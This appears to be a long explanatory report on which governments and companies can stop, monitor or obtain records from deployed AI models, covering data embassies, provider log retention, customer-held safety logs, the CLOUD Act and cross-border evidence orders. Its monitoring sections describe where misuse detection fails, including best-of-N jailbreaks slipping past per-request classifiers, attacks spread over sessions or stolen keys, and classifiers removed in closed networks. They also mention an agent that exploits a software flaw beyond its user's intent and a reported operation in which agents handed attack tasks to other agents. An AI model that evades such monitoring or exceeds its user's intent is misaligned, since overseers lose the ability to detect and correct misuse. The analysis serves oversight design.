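A user country's orders work only on companies with something to lose there. Since 2022, Italian, Greek, French and Dutch regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no EU office. In 2024 the Dutch regulator complained that the company did not seem to have changed its behaviour, and began considering whether it could hold the directors personally liable. A large developer with European customers and staff has far stronger reasons to comply, but a small one that sells through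 a website could ignore the fine, and the user country would then have to use network blocks.

### Can a host country order a rollback?

A host country that is prepared to shut down machines can stop a faulty version without the developer's help. Restoring the previous version depends on who still has the old weights.

Suppose the update that leaves medication doses out of discharge letters reaches hospitals across Germany. If AWS still has the old weights on its European servers, its German company would be able to put them back into service, and a German authority could try to order it to do so. The authority would need a law that allows such an order, and AWS might answer that its licence from Anthropic forbids restoring them.

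If Anthropic alone has the old version and keeps it in the United States, the German authority can do little more than threaten fines. An American export letter could also forbid Anthropic to send the weights, even if Germany ordered it to. The authority's realistic choice would be to ban the new version and hope Anthropic brings back the old one to keep its customers.

The Commission is in much the same position. Under Article 93, it could request that Anthropic withdraw the faulty version, and it could propose a return to the earlier one as a way to reduce a systemic risk. However, missing doses in discharge letters might not count as a systemic risk, because the Act reserves that term for large-scale harm. Article 93 also does not oblige developers to keep selling any model in Europe, so Anthropic could comply with a withdrawal request and leave German hospitals without a replacement.

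### Data embassies

Some host countries give up part of their power over a data centre by agreement. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the best-known treaty of this kind in June 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important state records, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state, so that its government could keep working after an invasion or a large cyberattack. Estonia's part of the building is inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search it without Estonia's consent.

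Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg resembles an embassy, but the usual rules on embassies did not clearly cover a room of servers in someone else's data centre, so the two countries wrote their own rules in a treaty. Luxembourg still physically controls the surroundings, so it could cut the power or the network connection. Estonia's remedy would be to complain that Luxembourg had broken the treaty.

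A government could also run an AI model in a data embassy. If Estonia installed an open-weight model on its own machines in its data embassy in Luxembourg, neither the host country nor the developer could lawfully switch it off by ordinary means. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg would offer little protection if Estonia only rented Claude through Amazon Bedrock, because AWS could withdraw the model remotely.

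Saudi Arabia has proposed a broader version that would also be open to companies. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment in April 2025. The kingdom had not enacted it by the end of that year, and the details could change before it does. The consultation text describes three types of hub:

| Type | Who would use it | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own purposes | The foreign government's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
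| Extended hub | A company that runs the data centre, and its customers | The foreign country's, under an agreement between the two governments |
| Virtual hub | Customers of a service provider in Saudi Arabia | For the customers' content, the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has designated |

The private hub is closest to Estonia's arrangement. The virtual hub differs most because it would give a foreign country's courts authority over customers' content in an otherwise ordinary Saudi data centre, and Saudi courts would help enforce the foreign courts' orders. If Germany were the designated state, a German court could rule on prompts that a hospital had stored in Riyadh.

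The foreign law that applies in a virtual hub would not necessarily give the foreign government power over the model. That law covers what customers store and process there, and a model that the service provider offers to everyone may not count as any customer's content. A customer that uploaded its own weights would have a stronger case that they are covered. Saudi Arabia would still control the police, the power stations and the cables, so the foreign government would have to trust it to keep its promise during a serious dispute.

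A host country cannot waive another country's law. If a German company used an American model in a Saudi hub, the US government could still order the developer to withdraw the model, and Saudi Arabia's promise of immunity would give the company no defence.

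## Who can watch what a model is asked and what it answers?

A company or government that could stop a model first has to notice that somebody is misusing it. Suppose a thief steals the German hospital's access key and uses the model to plan a bank break-in. The discharge letters keep arriving as usual, so the doctors notice nothing. Only a party that can read the thief's requests, or a stored copy of them, is likely to catch the theft early.

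On an ordinary server, the operator can always read the requests and answers, because the model needs readable text to produce an answer. Contracts, company rules and software settings determine whether anyone reads them, how long they are kept and who is told about a suspicious request.

### One request at a time, or thousands together

Classifiers check requests one at a time, in real time, and can block a request or send it to another model. According to AWS, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that, according to Anthropic, this happened in under 5% of sessions. Such a classifier needs no archive, since the operator can delete the text as soon as the classifier has checked it.

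Some attacks get past a program that judges each request separately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. The attacker still gets an answer if a classifier blocks only 299 of 300 variations.

The thief with the hospital's key could be more subtle and, over two weeks, ask the model to summarise the bank's job advertisements, explain an error message from its login page, tidy up a script and translate a ransom demand. An IT contractor or a translator could have sent any of these requests. They look like an attack only when somebody compares them, and an operator that deletes everything immediately cannot do that.

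Operators can keep less than the full text. Anthropic has kept the classifiers' results for some customers whose prompts it doesn't store, so that it can enforce its usage policy. A run of 299 blocked requests would show up in those results, but the thief's requests might never trigger a classifier. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. This protects privacy better than keeping everything, but it would miss the thief if no classifier flagged the requests.

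Attackers do spread their work out in this way. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The same analysis can catch an agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. There is therefore a strong reason to keep some data, but it is less clear why 30 days is the right period, since a patient attacker could work more slowly.

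### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Every prompt and answer must be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offers these models. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Opus 5, which drafts the hospital's letters, is not on the list, so the rule would affect the hospital only if it switched to a Covered Model.

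Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected businesses with "zero data retention", which means the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Banks, law firms and hospitals often want this. Businesses could keep it for older models but not for Fable 5.

By default, Anthropic doesn't let employees read conversations stored on its own service. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless the system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. It can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. The same article cites a report that Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own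 customers, had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention policy.

Bedrock's customers had more to object to, because AWS had until then kept their prompts away from model developers, and many companies had approved Bedrock for that reason. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a German user who called the new rule "a deal breaker for us" and expected many other European companies to agree. Another user had a contract with AWS that allowed it to process American health data, but none with Anthropic. These anonymous Reddit comments don't show how many customers stayed away, but the contractual problem was real, because a hospital that lets a new company see patient data has to update its data-processing agreements and its list of subcontractors before it sends the first prompt.

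Chris Farris of the security firm Securosis argued that AWS had given up its neutral position between customers and developers. He also complained that the setting that allowed sharing went live at the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to security teams. A customer could forbid the setting across its organisation, but AWS explained how only in a subsection of its documentation. The newer of Bedrock's two interfaces also recorded changes under a different name in AWS's activity log, so a security team that watched only the usual entries would have missed an employee switching the sharing on.

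### How Bedrock's rules changed

AWS has published at least two incompatible sets of rules for the same model, and they are easy to confuse because old copies remain online.

According to the 9 June launch post, customers had to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic to use Fable 5. The post said that the data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary" and that Anthropic required human review. The June version of AWS's documentation listed sharing with Anthropic as the only setting under which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would work.

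A July version of Anthropic's retention article already includes the newer rule that retained Bedrock data "stays in AWS", but Anthropic did not specify there whether its own reviewers could still look at the data. AWS settled this in its 1 September post launching Fable 5.1. Customers now had to choose a setting called "aws_review", under which the data stay with AWS and Amazon's staff carry out the human review.

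AWS keeps this arrangement in its current documentation, which covers Fable 5.2 and so dates from 9 November or later. A customer that agreed to sharing in June can leave the old setting in place, and AWS treats it like the new one. But AWS says that Bedrock does not share content with developers "today", so a cautious hospital would change the setting anyway. If AWS resumed sharing, a customer that had never withdrawn its June permission would be in a weak position to object.

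AWS's pages differ on how much its staff may read. The abuse detection page from autumn limits any human review to traffic flagged by a classifier, but the retention page allows AWS to review "any request" to a Fable model. Reviewers probably read very little, since nobody could read all the traffic. A hospital with a duty of medical confidentiality should still plan for the broader wording.

Under the new rules, Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to its model on Bedrock and has a say in which customers are exempt, but it can't see what the reviewers find. A customer such as a hospital can protect its privacy by leaving retention off, but Bedrock then rejects its requests to Fable models. The customer can switch retention on for a single project without changing its other projects, and the choice applies only in the AWS region where the customer makes it.

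AWS also publishes this documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers. That version mentions Fable 5 and 5.1, but AWS warns at the top that services may vary by region, so this doesn't show that customers can use either model there.

### Who holds the data on each platform

On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic has the role that AWS has on Bedrock. According to Microsoft documentation that predates Fable 5, a customer that buys Claude there accepts Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic, not Microsoft, is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Microsoft's zero-retention guarantees for OpenAI's models don't extend to Claude, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's support site. If the hospital picked the version of Claude that runs on Azure machines, the stored copies might be on Microsoft's hardware, but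 Anthropic would presumably still run the monitoring.

The table shows the position for Covered Models as of early December 2026. EFS stands for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a newer option that lets the customer hold the data.

| Platform | Who stores prompts and answers | Who analyses them | Whose staff may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, including Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
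| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS's |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, as data processor | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Anthropic's own service with EFS | The customer | Anthropic's automated systems | The customer's |
| Bedrock with EFS | The customer | AWS's automated systems | The customer's |

Google's Agent Platform works like Bedrock, with Google in place of AWS. Two hospitals could use the same model for the same letters, but a flagged letter might reach a reviewer at Anthropic for one hospital and at Amazon for the other.

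### Letting the customer hold the logs

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company says many of these customers understood why it wanted to keep data but found this hard to reconcile with their own obligations. Some must follow rules on who may see privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and they already employ people cleared to read them.

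Under the scheme, the prompts and answers go into storage that the customer rents from a cloud company. The customer encrypts them with its own keys, decides who has access and logs every access. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs that somebody has stolen a key or is seriously misusing the model, such as by trying to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons.

When the systems find something, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor answers. The customer's security team collects the report and can look up the conversations in its own storage. According to Pogorelec, no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations, and neither company uses them to train models or classifiers.

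The customer's keys let it control and record the monitoring software's access to the text, but they don't hide the text from the software, which has to decrypt it to search it. Wells Fargo describes this arrangement in Anthropic's announcement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." On Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company operates the detection, and the data never leave its cloud.

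Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic charges nothing for them, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers also have to provide the staff to review alerts. A large American bank has people on duty all night for this, while a regional hospital may have nobody looking at alerts between Friday evening and Monday morning.

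Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported that the scheme had entered public beta by 24 November. It works on Anthropic's own service, Bedrock and Google's platform, and Foundry support is still to come. Until it is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. On Bedrock this exception ends on 31 December 2026. The exception doesn't automatically cover a software company that builds a discharge-letter product on Claude and sells it to hospitals, because that isn't internal use. The company would need separate terms with Anthropic.

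Customers with the exception are still subject to real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception if it sees misuse. "Zero retention" therefore means that nobody stores the conversations for later, although software still scans them in real time.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed a similar system two weeks earlier, on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI plainly wanted customers to make that comparison. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some recent deployments had forced customers to let their provider keep sensitive content.

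Private Safety Processing also searches for patterns across related conversations. For zero-retention customers, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content but only the customer holds the encryption keys, so OpenAI's staff would be unable to read the text, even after a flag. The one legal exception is that OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

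When the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can check its own records and choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go to the customer and doesn't mention an equivalent signal for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's enforcement systems might still suspend an account automatically, but it is clearer that OpenAI's design alerts someone who can cut off the customer.

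OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August, and planned to start rolling it out and publish a technical white paper in September. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so it isn't possible to tell from the announcements how much safety, if any, a customer loses by choosing the more private arrangement.

### Who should hear the warning?

If a thief is using the hospital's key, the hospital is a good party to warn because it can tell at once that none of its staff would ask about a bank's login page, and it can cancel the key within minutes. A reviewer at Anthropic or AWS would have to guess whether the hospital had hired someone to test its security. The hospital would also be the best judge of an agent that had entered the wrong database by mistake. For incidents like these, customer-held logs protect patients' privacy and, if somebody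 reads the alerts, may even speed up the response.

The arrangement works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model. A company that uses a model to break into a competitor will not report itself, and a dishonest employee on the security team could quietly close the case. Anthropic and the cloud companies limit this risk by checking which organisations are eligible, and banks and hospitals are less likely than anonymous account holders to run attacks. But checking an organisation reveals little about each of the thousands of people who work there.

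OpenAI's limited signal reduces this problem but leaves the company with very little evidence for deciding whether to cut off a customer. If the system wrongly flags a hospital's research on a dangerous virus as severe biological misuse, OpenAI sees only the category and the severity. The hospital could clear itself by handing over the conversations, but these may contain the patient data that it adopted the system to protect. A customer that had misused the model would be unlikely to hand over anything.

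An attacker might also use keys stolen from five companies, leaving part of the evidence in each company's storage. Anthropic wants its monitoring to compare activity across accounts, but it didn't say in its announcement whether the software can do this when each customer holds its own data and keys. If it can't, each company's security team might see only a minor oddity and dismiss it.

Anthropic also learns less about new jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works against one customer will usually work against all of them, and only Anthropic can retrain the model to resist it. Under the ordinary Bedrock arrangement, AWS may see the jailbreak in its stored traffic but does not pass the prompts on to Anthropic. AWS could still describe the technique, as Amazon's researchers did in June with one they had found in their own tests. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, AWS's staff can't read the conversations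 either, so Anthropic may hear of the jailbreak only if the customer reports it.

For most hospitals and banks, the customer-held version is still the better choice, because stolen keys and misbehaving agents are more likely to harm them than their own management is. It would be safer if the provider also received a minimal signal for the most serious categories, as OpenAI does, and if a human at the provider had to speak to the customer before cutting off a hospital.

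### Monitoring inside a closed network

When a customer runs the weights in a closed network, none of the arrangements above sends anything back to the developer. AWS (2026) offers Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, its cloud regions for American government work, but the rules for Covered Models still apply there because AWS runs the service.

In a truly closed network, the refusals the developer trained into the model still work. Classifiers can also run if the developer supplies them and the customer leaves them on. However, the developer may be unable to read their results, as with Claude Gov's risk scores. The customer alone decides whether to keep logs, who searches them and what happens when a search finds something.

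A developer could use confidential computing to check that a customer had loaded the classifier before releasing the key that decrypts the model's weights. This would make the classifier harder to remove, at least on machines that nobody had tampered with. If the network were air-gapped, somebody would still have to carry the classifier's results out. New classifiers would also have to be carried in, so the network might lack protection against a jailbreak that the developer had already fixed elsewhere.

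If a foreign ministry used such a model to plan attacks on another country's hospitals, the developer would probably learn of it only from a leak or from the victims. If the model's weights were open, the developer might never learn that the ministry had a copy.

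## When can one country obtain model records held in another?

To read an old prompt stored in another country, a government needs a company that can retrieve the stored copy and that its own courts can punish. It doesn't need access to the server itself. American law adopted this approach in 2018, after a long dispute over emails stored in Ireland.

In December 2013 a federal magistrate in New York signed a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer whom agents suspected of drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States. It refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin, although its American staff could have retrieved them without leaving the United States. The trial court held the company in contempt. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2016 because enforcing the warrant would have applied the statute it was issued under outside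 the United States, which Congress had not authorized, according to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

The appeals court reasoned that any invasion of the customer's privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would have to open the emails. The outcome therefore depended on where the emails were stored, even though storage locations were becoming arbitrary. Google's systems already moved files between countries automatically, and other American judges ordered Google to obey similar warrants. Under the appeals court's rule, a discharge letter sent to an AI model on a global route could have been protected if AWS processed and kept it in Paris, but not if AWS processed and kept it in Ohio.

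The government appealed. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, and prosecutors obtained a new warrant under it. On 17 April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) found that the two sides had nothing left to dispute and vacated the appeals court's judgment without deciding what the old law had meant.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

The Act's core provision is section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve, back up or disclose a customer's communications and records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the information is inside or outside the United States.

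Congress did not define "control". In other disputes, American courts have asked whether a company has the legal right to obtain the records, and some have asked whether it can obtain them in practice. A parent company usually controls what its wholly owned subsidiary holds, so AWS could hardly refuse to hand over records on the ground that a German subsidiary runs the building in Frankfurt. The test can also limit what a company must hand over, so a warrant served on Anthropic would not produce the logs that AWS keeps for Bedrock.

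A foreign provider can receive such a warrant too if it does enough business in the United States for an American court to have jurisdiction over it.

Investigators still need legal authorization, and Section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets stricter requirements for more private information. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, payment details and session times. For most other customer records, investigators need a court order based on specific facts that show the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. The statute lets them obtain some message contents by subpoena if they notify the customer, but since a 2010 appeals court ruling on email, federal investigators have generally obtained a warrant for contents, which requires a judge to find probable cause.

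Officials can also tell a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve for 90 days any records it already has, and they can renew the request once. If AWS is due to delete a prompt tomorrow under its 30-day rule, a prosecutor can send a letter to have it kept for up to six months, but can't use the letter to recover a prompt that AWS never stored.

None of these provisions lets the government shut a model down, though politicians often mention the CLOUD Act alongside fears of a kill switch. When Henna Virkkunen presented the EU's technology sovereignty package in June 2026, she promised that nobody would have a "kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, and in the same press conference singled out the CLOUD Act as an obstacle for American providers. Chavez criticises her for treating two separate powers as one. Washington used export controls to cut off access to Fable 5 in June,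 so even a complete defence against CLOUD Act warrants would not have preserved a European government's access.

### The motion to quash and the two agreements

A provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand for message contents on the grounds that it conflicts with foreign law. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. To qualify, a government must have an agreement in force with the United States, and its own laws must give providers similar chances to object.

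Even then, the judge may cancel the demand only after finding that disclosure would break the foreign law, that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that the interests of justice favour cancellation. The judge weighs, among other things, the importance of the evidence, the likely penalties abroad and whether investigators could get the information in time by less damaging means. The provider normally doesn't have to hand anything over while the motion is pending.

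According to Chavez, the United States has agreements in force with the United Kingdom and Australia. The British one took effect in October 2022 and the Australian one in January 2024. AWS might therefore be able to file this motion for a hospital in Manchester, but not for one in Munich. For the German hospital, it would have to rely on older case law about comity, which Congress left in place. That case law gives judges more freedom, so the outcome is harder to predict.

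The agreements were designed mainly to speed up requests in both directions. Without one, US law generally forbids an American provider from giving message contents to a foreign government, even if a foreign court has ordered it. Under the British agreement, British investigators of serious crimes can send an order straight to a company in California, but they may not target US persons or people in the United States. The US Justice Department told Congress that British authorities had sent more than 20,000 requests by October 2024, while American agencies had sent 63 to British providers. The countries that complain most about the CLOUD Act's reach might gain a good deal from an agreement of their own.

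### Are prompts, safety logs and weights covered?

Congress wrote these definitions in 1986, when a "remote computing service" meant something like a company that processed a hospital's payroll on its mainframe. The term covers businesses that offer computer storage or processing to the public over an electronic communications system. A business whose model turns a doctor's notes into a letter fits that description fairly well. Section 2703 probably covers the model's outputs too, because it includes material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent.

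AWS is the easier case because it sells storage and processing. Anthropic and OpenAI probably qualify when they serve the public directly, though this is open to dispute. The relevant paragraph of section 2703 applies when a provider holds communications solely to store or process them and may not use the contents for other services. A business contract that bans training on customer data fits these conditions well, but a consumer chatbot whose developer may train on conversations is a weaker fit. One could also argue that the chatbot's developer is a party to the conversation rather than a neutral processor, just as an airline is a party to a booking made on its website.

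These arguments matter less for foreign users than they might seem to. If a developer fell outside the statute, section 2713 would not apply to it, but its customers would also lose the statute's limits on disclosure. Prosecutors could still use an ordinary search warrant for data in the United States or a grand jury subpoena for records abroad. In the 1980s, American courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia more than $1.8 million for delays in producing records from its Caribbean branches, although the bank argued that local secrecy law prevented disclosure.

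| Record | Probable treatment under the statute | What US investigators would normally need |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Message contents | Warrant |
| Customer's name, payment details, session times and network addresses | Basic account records | Subpoena |
| Classifier scores and most other usage data | Other records about a customer | Court order based on specific facts |
| A safety report that describes a conversation | Probably message contents | Warrant |
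| Weights that a customer has fine-tuned with its own data | Arguably contents that the provider stores for the customer | Warrant |
| The developer's own weights | Not covered | Ordinary subpoena or search warrant |

Safety reports are hard to classify because federal law counts information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message as contents. A reader could learn almost nothing about a prompt from a risk score of 0.8 alone. But a report that someone using the hospital's account had asked how to get past a bank's login page would reveal what the prompt was about, even without quoting it.

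Investigators who wanted a developer's own weights, perhaps to find out whether somebody had planted a backdoor, would have to use the same procedures as for a company's blueprints, because the weights are neither a customer's communication nor a record about a customer. Anthropic could contest a subpoena for its weights as unreasonable, and would surely do so given their value.

### Live surveillance and Section 702

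In a criminal case, agents can use a CLOUD Act warrant to obtain stored records, but they generally need a wiretap order to read prompts as they arrive. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause of a listed crime and be satisfied that ordinary methods would not work. The order lasts up to 30 days and can be renewed. A court can make the provider help, but with as little interference with its service as possible. In 2003 an appeals court refused to let the FBI listen through a car's emergency communication system because the eavesdropping stopped the system from working, so a wiretap order would be a poor way to disable a model.

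Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has given intelligence agencies a broader power. It let them require American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government can require help from remote computing services and, since 2024, from many other companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. These categories clearly include AWS and probably include Anthropic.

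Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it, but the surveillance continues for now. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorisations and directives to providers remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court can still hold a provider in contempt for refusing to comply. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the court approved a one-year authorisation in March and that agencies may continue collecting until 17 March 2027.

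Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to add the renewal to the annual defence bill. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to get an order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Congress is mainly debating whether the FBI should need a warrant to search material collected under Section 702 for Americans' messages. Such a rule would not protect patients in Germany. An intelligence agency would have no interest in most discharge letters, but it might want one about a foreign minister's heart condition. The separate executive order on tapping networks abroad would remain in force even if Section 702 ended permanently.

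### Laws that forbid disclosure

A provider that obeys an American warrant may break the law where its customer lives. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), under which one government asks another to collect evidence for it. Europe's data protection authorities accept that a company may sometimes answer a foreign demand without such an agreement, but the company needs a legal basis for the disclosure and a separate ground for sending the data abroad, and the foreign order alone provides neither. Unlawful transfers carry the GDPR's highest fines.

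Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends a similar idea to non-personal data that cloud companies hold in the EU. Such data could include a manufacturer's technical prompts or the weights of a model it has fine-tuned. The cloud company must take reasonable steps to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with European law. If no treaty applies, it may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires such orders to be specific and proportionate and allows a court to hear the company's objections. A normal American warrant for one suspect's files might meet these requirements. The company must also tell the customer before it complies, unless a criminal investigation requires secrecy.

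Companies have less discretion in China, where the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, prohibit anyone from giving a foreign court or police force data stored in the country without official approval. A developer in Hangzhou that received an American subpoena for its users' prompts would have to ask the Chinese authorities first, and they could leave the request unanswered.

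Blocking laws of this kind don't bind American judges, who weigh them against the American interest in the evidence and often order disclosure anyway. In 2019 the appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had withheld records in an investigation of North Korea's finances. The banks had argued that Chinese law required them to go through the treaty process. A company in this position ends up comparing the penalties for breaking each country's law, and its argument in an American court is weak if its own government seldom enforces the blocking law.

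### A US warrant for the hospital's logs

Suppose the thief with the hospital's stolen key used Opus 5 to break into a bank in Ohio, and the FBI wants the prompts. The hospital has set Bedrock to save its requests and answers in storage it rents from AWS in Frankfurt.

A prosecutor would probably first send AWS a preservation letter so that it keeps a copy of the records. The prosecutor would then ask an American magistrate for a warrant, and perhaps for an order forbidding AWS to tell the hospital. AWS could reply that the FBI should ask the hospital directly. Justice Department guidance from 2017 favours going to a business customer first, and the hospital, as a victim, has good reason to help. But if agents suspected somebody in the hospital's IT department, they would have good reason to keep the warrant secret.

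If the prosecutor insisted, AWS could argue that disclosure would break the GDPR and German medical secrecy. It couldn't use the statutory motion, since Germany has no agreement, and a judge might well decide that a bank robbery outweighed the German objections. If so, AWS staff would copy the logs from Frankfurt without asking a German court. American investigators commonly receive everything in an account for a given period and search it afterwards, so letters about hundreds of patients could go to Ohio along with the thief's request about the bank's login page.

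If AWS manages the encryption keys, it can give the agents readable text. If the hospital encrypts the logs itself and keeps the keys on its own premises, AWS can hand over only encrypted files and readable account records, such as the times of requests and the network addresses they came from. Those addresses might be the most useful evidence for this investigation. To get the prompts, the FBI could ask the hospital, or send a treaty request to Germany and let a German court decide.

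"Customer-managed" keys often sit in the cloud company's own key service, where the customer sets the rules for their use. AWS says its staff can't extract such keys, which is a real barrier. But AWS still runs the system that decrypts the files, and it is less clear what a court could make it do with that system. Customers can easily mistake this arrangement for the stronger one, in which the key never enters AWS and that question doesn't arise.

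Encrypting stored logs doesn't protect a prompt while the model is processing it, so a government could in principle use a wiretap or an intelligence directive to obtain the text at that point. Confidential computing may eventually make this much harder. The hospital's encryption keys also don't cover copies that AWS makes for its own purposes, such as the 30 days of prompts it would keep if the hospital switched to Fable 5.1 under the ordinary retention rule.

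A government can also order a company to provide access to encrypted data. In early 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to do this for encrypted cloud backups. Apple then stopped offering new users in Britain its strongest encryption for those backups.

### Canada's case against OVH

European cloud companies advertise protection from American warrants, but those that sell worldwide can receive similar orders from other countries. In April 2024, the Canadian federal police obtained an order requiring the French company OVH to hand over the subscriber and account data behind four network addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police did not ask for the contents of any messages.

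OVH's Canadian subsidiary answered that it had no technical access to the parent company's data, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. The parent said that it didn't operate in Canada and that French law forbade it to comply. The law, a blocking statute from 1968, bars companies from giving foreign authorities information that touches on French security, sovereignty or public order. A government office helps companies handle such demands and monitors compliance with the law, according to a French government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. The penalties are up to six months in prison and a fine of €90,000, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*.

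An Ontario judge upheld the order against both companies on 25 September 2025. The judge found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, partly because OVH runs data centres there and presents itself online as one global business. French officials had confirmed that the blocking law applied and had offered to speed up a treaty request. But the judge thought France was unlikely to prosecute and held that the police did not have to use the treaty.

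privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025) attacks the ruling on several grounds. The leading Canadian precedent involved Craigslist, which had promised to obey a Canadian order if it received one, whereas OVH's parent company rejected Canadian jurisdiction from the start. The judge also treated the subsidiary's help in an earlier case as evidence that it controlled the group's data. The lawyer who wrote the critique advises companies on police demands, so it is hardly neutral, but this point is a strong one. A subsidiary that can ask its parent for a favour does not control the parent's files. The ruling also gives subsidiaries a reason to stop helping the police voluntarily.

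Before this ruling, a Quebec court had already approved an order for data that Snapchat stored in California and could not access from Canada, as McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* describes.

OVH did not hand over the data by the 27 October 2025 deadline and sought a review of the decision. On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. It said they would contest the charges "fully and vigorously". It also said that France could process a treaty request within weeks. If that estimate is right, Canada could have had the data long ago without making a French company choose which country's criminal law to obey.

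If passed, Canada's Bill C-22 would also let courts authorise police to request subscriber and transmission data directly from foreign platforms. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, expects the bill to weaken privacy safeguards.

### European orders that cross borders

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let an authority in one member state send an order for data directly to a provider's establishment or legal representative in another. As under the CLOUD Act, the order applies wherever the data are stored. The provider normally has 10 days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it does not comply. Some 85% of investigations now involve digital data, according to the French Ministry of Justice's *Circulaire relative à l’accès aux données détenues par les fournisseurs de services* (2026), and treaty requests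 can take months.

There are more safeguards than in the American statute. A judge must approve orders for message contents, and the crime must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. In many cases, authorities in the provider's host country receive a copy of the order and can refuse it. Investigators should normally go first to the data controller, which is the hospital in the case of discharge letters. They can go to the controller's cloud company instead if they can't identify the controller or if asking it might harm the investigation.

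It is unclear which AI services the Regulation covers. It applies to communication services, but it applies to services that store or process data for users only if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot that keeps years of conversations for its users probably meets that condition. A model that responds to requests from a hospital's software and then discards the text may not, though the cloud storage service where the hospital keeps its logs would.

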